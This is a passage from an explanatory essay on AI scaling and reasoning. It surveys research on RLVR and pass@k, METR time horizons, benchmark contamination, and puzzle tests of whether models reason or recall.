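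The gains also shrink as the model makes more attempts. In the example above, the first ten attempts add 65 percentage points and the next ten add 23. OpenAI's o3 preview likewise needed far more computing power for a modest further gain on the ARC puzzles. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later answer, but pays for the model's thinking each time someone asks a question.

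Longer chains can even reduce accuracy. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which accuracy on maths and logic problems fell as chains grew longer, or rose and then fell. A longer chain gives a model more time to find a mistake, but also more time to make one or abandon a correct answer. R1-Zero's answers became longer and more accurate during the same training run, but this doesn't show that lengthening a given answer would improve it.

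### How much does size still matter?

Laber and colleagues then ran their own experiment on how model size affects reasoning with written steps. They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller models to reproduce R1's behaviour. The models had to add a list of numbers between 0 and 100, decide whether a string of brackets was properly nested, decide whether a string of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. They varied problem length from 2 to 500 items and tried 100 problems at each length.

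For addition, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the list grew, consistent with the p^n calculation. Laber and colleagues summarized how slowly each model's accuracy decayed with a characteristic length, which was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied this length by about 1.6, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85). The average estimated exponents for the other tasks were also between 0 and 1, so the length of problem a model could handle grew more slowly than its number of parameters.

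The researchers read this as a reason to doubt "naïve scaling". Each added parameter helps less than the one before, but the exponent, 0.69, is quite high compared with those in the scaling laws for text prediction. It means that a model needs about 2.7 times as many parameters to handle a list twice as long. If the training data grew in proportion, that would take about 7.5 times as much computing power, whereas halving the avoidable loss in Hoffmann's formula takes about 100 times as much. On this task, larger models gained reliability much faster than one would predict from the loss alone.

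This is a narrow test, though. All five models learned from R1, and the largest came from a different family than the other four, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of size. Adding 300 small numbers also doesn't require deciding what to do next.

Laber and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a correct answer. When the task was to find an item in a list, doubling the list's length made correct answers 43% to 48% longer, depending on the model. Since larger models use more computation per token, they also use more to answer the same problem correctly. Laber and colleagues suggest that current training may be responsible, because it rewards correctness but not brevity. They also point out that any step-by-step procedure needs a certain number of steps, which limits how much shorter the answers could become.

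### New ability, or easier access to old ability?

R1-Zero learned from questions that it already answered correctly some of the time. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), may only make existing successes more frequent. If so, pretraining determines which problems a model can ever solve, and broad scaling depends on narrow scaling for anything new.

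Researchers study this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers chosen at random are all wrong. With ten answers, two of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

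Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on the first attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

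| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on one attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve given many attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a similar model solved 19 of the 30 problems after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Before RLVR, it had solved those 19 and four others.

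Lucky guesses could explain such a result, since an AIME answer is just a whole number. Yue and colleagues read the working behind successes on the hardest AIME problems and found that the untrained model had produced at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge. They also found that it gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training a small model on text from a stronger one raised its score for every number of attempts. (That stronger model was R1, so this leaves open how much R1 itself had learned through reinforcement learning.)

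RLVR is still useful despite the fall in the last column. Few people would want 256 answers to a question without knowing which was right, so going from 10% to 28% on one attempt closes part of the reliability gap. But if the result held for much longer training and larger models, it would be a serious limit on what reinforcement learning could add.

### What later experiments found

In the 2025 paper ProRL, Nvidia researchers had already argued the opposite, that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the range of problems a model can solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest why pass@256 can fall even while a model learns something new.

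If training samples eight answers to a problem and one is correct, that suggests a success rate of about one in eight. The model is then almost certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. Chen and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter model. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training set, its score on one attempt barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

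When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had been wrong, its pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. This is a little surprising, because with no correct answers to reinforce, training could only make wrong answers less likely. DeepSeek's formula would have skipped those problems. They also followed individual problems through ordinary training. Some that the model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more became unsolvable.

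That doesn't prove the newly solved problems were impossible before. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that this family of algorithms can't make progress if the original model never produces a correct answer. But a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so the practical question is how rare a solution can be before training misses it.

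*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines this for problems that the original model rarely solves. Training can make a model favour its usual approach before the rare correct one has turned up often enough to receive much reward, so the model loses a solution it could previously find.

Not every run has this effect. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that a model's score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They still conclude that training mostly brought out existing knowledge. Simple classifiers for detecting reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity did about equally well throughout training, so the model apparently had not come to represent mistakes more clearly. However, its one-attempt score rose by only about three points, so there may not have been much internal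 change to find.

The distinction between old and new ability also becomes less clear over a long chain of steps. If a problem had 50 independent steps and a model got each one right 70% of the time, it would solve the problem about once in 55 million attempts, so no realistic test would record a success. If training raised the accuracy per step to 95%, the model would solve the problem about 8% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives this explanation for abilities that seem to appear during RLVR.

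Models can also learn to combine familiar steps in new ways. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of joined problems, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after the same training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. Average accuracy measures reliability rather than pass@k, so these results don't answer Yue directly, but memorising the training pairs would not have been enough to produce them.

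*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found something similar with a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with shapes they had not practised. They still struggled with certain deeply nested expressions, even when they could solve others with at least as many levels.

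Much of the disagreement may come from researchers starting with different models. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asks whether a model, before reinforcement learning, can perform each step alone and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it does both, reinforcement learning makes success more frequent. If it can perform the steps but almost never combines them, the training may fail because there is nothing to reward. Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Some versions that performed every step reliably still failed to improve with reinforcement learning, but they gained substantially from it after they were given a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps.

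Qu's account fits most of the results, although three small models are weak evidence for a general rule. It suggests that pretraining sets a starting point rather than a fixed limit. A developer can change the starting point with worked examples, or use easier problems to build up to harder ones, and then continue with reinforcement learning. None of these experiments has shown a model learning an entirely unfamiliar method only from feedback on whether its answers were right.

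### How much can a model do without written steps?

If models depend completely on their chains of thought, they should do poorly when they have to answer immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested this on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The researchers told Astra to answer immediately, without planning or checking, and confirmed that it had used no hidden reasoning tokens. They ran 37 sets of tests and estimated its time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

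A fitted curve relates the model's success rate to how long people take on each question, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. But Astra scored 98% or more on ten sets of tests, and the collection had too few long tasks to show where its performance would drop. The main fit, which used the 31 sets with short answers, put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit on that estimate.

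To get a more sensible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had separately estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

The same researchers had estimated 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, with a very wide margin of error. Their earlier paper, *Think Fast*, used data up to April 2026. Its median forecast was that horizons without a chain of thought could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the bottom of Astra's range is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

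The imaginary tasks strongly affect this result. The middle estimate is over an hour with only one added set, but can be as low as 13 minutes with twenty. A reader of the post objected that the assumption overrides what the fitted curve predicts. Leaving out the real tests on which Astra's success hardly varied gives about 9 minutes, though that probably understates its ability because it removes the tests Astra did best on. Requiring an 80% success rate puts all the short-answer estimates below two minutes.

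Astra's raw scores don't depend on any of these assumptions. On competition mathematics, it scored 77% without written steps, against 39% for GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 92% against 28%, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 55% against 1%. It remained weak on sudoku, at 31%, and on a related number puzzle called KenKen, at 15%.

The ARC result complicates the earlier contrast between models that answered directly and those that reasoned first. The tests used a short-answer format, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a high score on these puzzles evidently no longer requires a written chain of reasoning. The cause of the improvement is less clear. Astra may have improved through more pretraining, or reinforcement learning on long chains may have made the model more capable in a single pass.

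The researchers also put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, and Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. Extending the list to 1,000 brought no further gain. Since the numbers contained no information about the problem, the improvement supports the idea that extra tokens help partly by letting a model do more computation.

### Does this count as scaling?

Training models to reason was a change of method, so it isn't scaling in the narrow sense. It has also changed where developers use their computing power. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, because it focused on scaling later stages of training with a smaller model. Earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where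 have the really big AI models gone?*

More pretraining may still improve models, though. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Llama 3 models of different sizes to predict how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4 with ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. On this account, developers turned to smaller models because other parts of training offered larger gains for less money. That would be a good reason to pause enlarging models even if larger ones were still better.

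Marcus also complains that companies now rely on conventional programming. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose source code leaked in March 2026. Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, meaning ordinary programs with explicit rules, and said the product vindicated what he had argued since 2001. He calls systems that combine a language model with symbolic code neurosymbolic. In his view, the model's need for so much added code is evidence against the claim that language models only needed to get bigger.

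Infobae reports that in 2024 OpenAI trained a model to produce answers in an exact format and reached 93% on its own test, then reached 100% by adding a program that blocked any other format. R1-Zero also depended on ordinary programs to check its maths and code, because without them the training method would have had no reliable way to tell which answers to reward.

But the amount of code is a poor guide to what produces the reasoning. Infobae cites an estimate that 98.4% of Claude Code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model. Apart from the visual interface, he said, most of what remains handles security, permissions and automatic checks. This resembles Sutton's pattern, with people removing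 hand-written guidance as the general method improves. ARC-AGI-3 scores also rose while the minimal harness stayed the same, which suggests that the improvement came from the models.

Marcus also cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Altman bets that researchers can still find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on earlier networks. Marcus takes this as a sign that insiders are losing faith. But someone can expect a better architecture without thinking that the current one has reached its limit.

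Defenders of broad scaling can reasonably count reinforcement learning and inference compute as forms of scaling, since both improve results when developers use more compute. R1-Zero became more accurate over thousands of training steps, and more accurate again when it produced 16 answers rather than one. But compute alone didn't produce the advance. Researchers first had to find a training signal that kept working at scale, and the scaling laws for pretraining couldn't be used to predict when they would. For work that no program can check, developers may still need a similar discovery.

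## How much of the gap have successive models closed?

Models have closed most of the gap on problems whose answers a program can check, but much less of it on work that a person has to judge. Test scores and experience with real work have diverged during 2026, as scores neared the maximum while people who gave models real work kept sending much of it back.

### Scores from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Three measures cover different parts of the period. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, arranged in tiers, with research-level problems in Tier 4. Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many academic subjects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates 50% time horizons from software tasks.

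| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Humanity's Last Exam | METR 50% time horizon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | — | — | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | — | — | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 (April 2025) | — | — | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4) |
| Best model when Tier 4 appeared (July 2025) | about 5% | — | — |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | — | — | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | — | 37.5% | — |
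| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | — | 25.2% | 5.3 h (2.8–12.2) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | — | 34.5% | 5.9 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | — | — | 12 h (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | — | — | at least 16 h |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 98% | — | about a working week |

Brackets show METR's confidence intervals, and dashes mark missing scores. METR published the horizons up to Opus 4.5 in January 2026, before correcting an error that affected its estimates. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Astra's horizon comes from a new set of tasks, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

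FrontierMath also changed. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch replaced it with a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection. The 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is 42 of those 43 problems. Errors at that rate would explain only a small part of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved 5% of the full set would have solved about 9% of the sound problems, still far below 98%.

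Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, warns that the companies themselves reported the scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 reached 41.0% in its Deep Think mode, so at the end of 2025 the leading models still missed more than half the questions. There is no obvious human score to compare with this, because a specialist would do well in one subject and badly in most of the others. Of the three measures, only METR's horizon includes a comparison to people.

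The table omits two newer models: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, and its closest rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI compares them on tests of professional work, including Agents' Last Exam, where it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points above Fable 5.2. The comparison with Fable is a little uneven because GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

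### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first has to find out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next steps. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against the human time:

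P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which P is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

A 12-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an experienced employee who already knew it would need less time.

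METR needs tasks that the model fails to find where the curve crosses 50%, and it is running out of them. The set it adopted in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to limit its horizon from above. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this is why the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned readers to take the noise in these estimates seriously. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it noted that values above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set.

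On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons keep doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

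The exact horizons are uncertain. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but it could change too if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

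*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises another problem with reading the growth as steady. It reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose with length much as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth from GPT-4 to the models of early 2025 was within this easier range, while the later growth, from one hour to many, was above it.

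### What the 80% horizon reveals about reliability

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results: a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Each model would then have a half-life, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model with a half-life of one hour would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task and a 12.5% chance of finishing a three-hour one. The calculation is the same as LeCun's, but with minutes of work instead of tokens.

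This account can be tested because it implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. With a half-life of h, the success rate over time t is 2^(−t/h), which equals 50% when t is h and 80% when t is about 0.32h.

In METR's results, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) is much shorter than its 50% horizon. GPT-4's 80% horizon was 37 seconds, about a sixth of its 50% horizon. On METR's older tasks, GPT-5's was 25 minutes, under a fifth of its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). For Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio is nearer a tenth, so a model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks reaches even 80% reliability only on tasks of little more than an hour.

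That sounds worse than Ord's account, and for short tasks it is. For long tasks it is better. If success falls from 80% to 50% over a tenfold increase in length, METR's curve has it falling only to 20% over the next tenfold increase. Under a constant risk of failure it would fall to 0.1%. (For Opus 4.6 that second point would be a task of 120 hours, far beyond anything METR had tested, so only the shape of the curve matters here.)

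The most likely reason for such a gentle slope is that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for a model. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, results would have been mixed on nearly all of these tasks.

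Mixing two kinds of task is enough to lower the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the others. Within each group, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, as in Ord's account. For the two groups together, success falls to 80% on tasks of about 44 minutes and to 50% on tasks of about 4.9 hours, a ratio of about a seventh.

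On this reading, the low ratio is a sign of uneven ability. Many failures come from tasks the model can't do, where trying again won't help much, rather than from errors that accumulate at a steady rate. This also weakens the idea that models fail at long tasks simply because the tasks are long.

I would not call this settled — the measurements are too rough.

Errors in the human times flatten the fitted curve by themselves, because they make some tasks seem longer or shorter than they are. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons also may not be falling steadily from one model to the next. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, which could be as much as a quarter of its 50% horizon.

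But in OpenAI's internal figures, as in METR's, success falls much more slowly with task length than the half-life account predicts. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. With a constant risk of failure, as the half-life account assumes, doubling the length should have squared the success rate, giving about 21%. This isn't a clean test, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over.

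Many jobs need better than 80% reliability. If a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability had a constant risk of failure throughout a task, its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes. If its success rate instead fell as gradually with task length as Opus 4.6's does, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take a large number of very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

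### How a score can be too high

If a test question and its answer were in the training text, a model can recall the answer without working it out. Its score is then weak evidence of how it would do on a new question. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, and found that leading models had been trained on some of them.

In the same audit, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Faulty tests normally make scores too low, but they also reward memory, because a model that has seen the expected solution can pass a test that an equally good solution would fail. A model relying only on the descriptions would struggle to get much above 84%, and by December 2025 the reported scores for both GPT-5.2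 and Opus 4.5 were 80% or slightly more. At that point, the score doesn't show whether a further gain comes from better programming or better recall.

Narrow training can raise a score even without a leak. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's longer tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which companies already train for because customers want those skills. At the time, only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most, so solving one or two more could considerably lengthen a model's measured time horizon. The essay argues that progress on these tasks may not carry over to others, though it doesn't accuse anyone of gaming the measure on purpose.

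Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources and rarely penalize a mistake. METR itself listed these differences from real work, and it found that models did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Witkin's conclusion seems too strong, because a rise in task length from minutes to many hours is hard to dismiss on any honestly chosen set of tasks. But the criticism is a good reason to look at work done outside fixed tests.

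### Mathematics that nobody had solved

A model can't have seen a published solution to an open problem in its training text, although that text may contain most of the ideas needed for one. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems. In October 2026 the company also released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model.

Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks that each step follows from the previous ones. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result is new and valuable. The other manuscripts had no such check when they appeared, and OpenAI said they could contain errors. The number 722 doesn't show how often the model succeeds, because it excludes the problems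 on which the model made no progress.

Even with those reservations, this is hard to reconcile with the view that models only repeat what people have written. But proof is the kind of work that suits models best, because a program can check it.

### Work that people have to judge

In the OpenAI figures, agents' success rates vary widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 25% at writing code for running models and 29% at building environments for training and testing. They are improving quickly. In March they had completed only 23% of the 2-to-4-hour tasks, half the later figure, although OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

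Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 and 41 times too high. But those extrapolations start from a general index of ability. The 4 hours reported for Mythos Preview is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Naam also mentions an estimate that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. That alone could explain most of the difference, so his figures are better evidence that METR's hours don't match hours of ordinary office work than that its trend is false.

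Agents that fail often can still be very useful. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The staff also said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people.

The Remote Labor Index sets a harder standard by testing models on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the results with a professional's work. When the test came out, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The rise is steep, but Fable 5 still fell short on most projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at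 real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Research also requires deciding what to try. METR tested this with a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as they can. The volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and by METR's rough estimate each further 1% took them about 16 hours, or $2,500. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models each had up to $10,000 to improve on an advanced version of the volunteers' work. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

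METR's November update suggests that newer models still have this weakness. METR asked models to design tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Misreading what a user wants is a more everyday failure of judgment. The commentator thezvi collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and concluded that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wants. At the company Every, which tried the model on its own work, nobody switched back to it, and testers found that it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish. Other users praised it, including several who work on mathematics and said it had helped them with hard proofs or projects. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment. One of the few relevant measurements, however, favors Astra. It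 scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a benchmark called GDPx, compared with 9.3% for Fable 5.2, partly because it asked for permission before acting.

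## Do the models reason, or do they recall patterns?

Most of what people ask of models is much closer to existing text than open problems in mathematics are, so a model that gives a right answer may have recalled it rather than reasoned its way there. Researchers try to tell the two apart by keeping a problem's logic the same while changing its wording or moving it further from anything the model is likely to have read, then checking whether accuracy holds.

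### One problem, altered

Suppose Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5. She has 4 × 6 − 5 = 19 left. A model that had only memorised this problem might answer 19 instead of 75 when Omar buys 7 trays of 12 eggs and breaks 9. Adding that 3 of the trays are blue doesn't change the answer, but a model that has learned to use every number in a school problem might subtract 3 and answer 72. A longer version could have Omar buying and breaking eggs on fifty different days. Solving it takes no new skill, but few textbooks contain such a problem.

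Accuracy may fall after one of these changes because the model relied on memory, but also because the new problem is harder. Multiplying 7 by 12 is harder than multiplying 4 by 6, for people as well, and a problem with fifty steps has more room for error than one with two. The clearest test would also give people the original and changed problems, but most of the experiments below did not do this.

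GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, made this approach well known. They turned school arithmetic problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. The models of the time became less accurate when only the numbers changed, and adding an irrelevant remark could greatly reduce their accuracy.

New names and numbers alone no longer cause models much trouble, at least on simple tasks. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li et al., 2026) randomised both in all its problems. Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, still kept track of a coin through 50 possible flips 98.7% of the time.

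New exams provide a similar test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 exam. The researchers suspected that the older questions had leaked into the training data.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

To avoid published exams, Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles they could make harder step by step without changing the rules.

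| Puzzle | Task | What makes it harder | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | More disks (n) | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers in a row that has one empty space | More checkers of each colour (n) | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | More pairs | 11 moves for three pairs |
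| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | More blocks | Depends on the pattern |

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 31 moves with five disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. A program checked every move, so the researchers could see whether an attempt succeeded and, if not, where it first went wrong. They ran each model 25 times at each level and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. They could compare reasoning with direct answers for two pairs of models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

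On the easiest puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as or better than the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, even when both kinds had the same inference compute. This counts a little against Yue's finding that untrained models catch up when they get enough attempts. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored zero.

As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models' accuracy fell gradually and then dropped to almost nothing. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. In its chains of thought, Claude often found the solution to easy puzzles early but then kept trying wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it tended to settle on an early wrong answer and never correct it.

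Two further results bear more directly on recall. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Claude also solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed the 11-move River Crossing, typically after about four moves. They suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training.

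### Objections, retests and what survives

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen credits mostly to Claude Opus, identified a mistake in the original study. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the study included such cases and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them. The mistake doesn't explain the models' poor results, because most models were already failing at three pairs, which is solvable.

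Lawsen also argued that the models hit their output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution needs roughly 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers above 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse there. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early on their own. He cites one that wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Early stopping surely happens sometimes, but it doesn't explain illegal moves near the start. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

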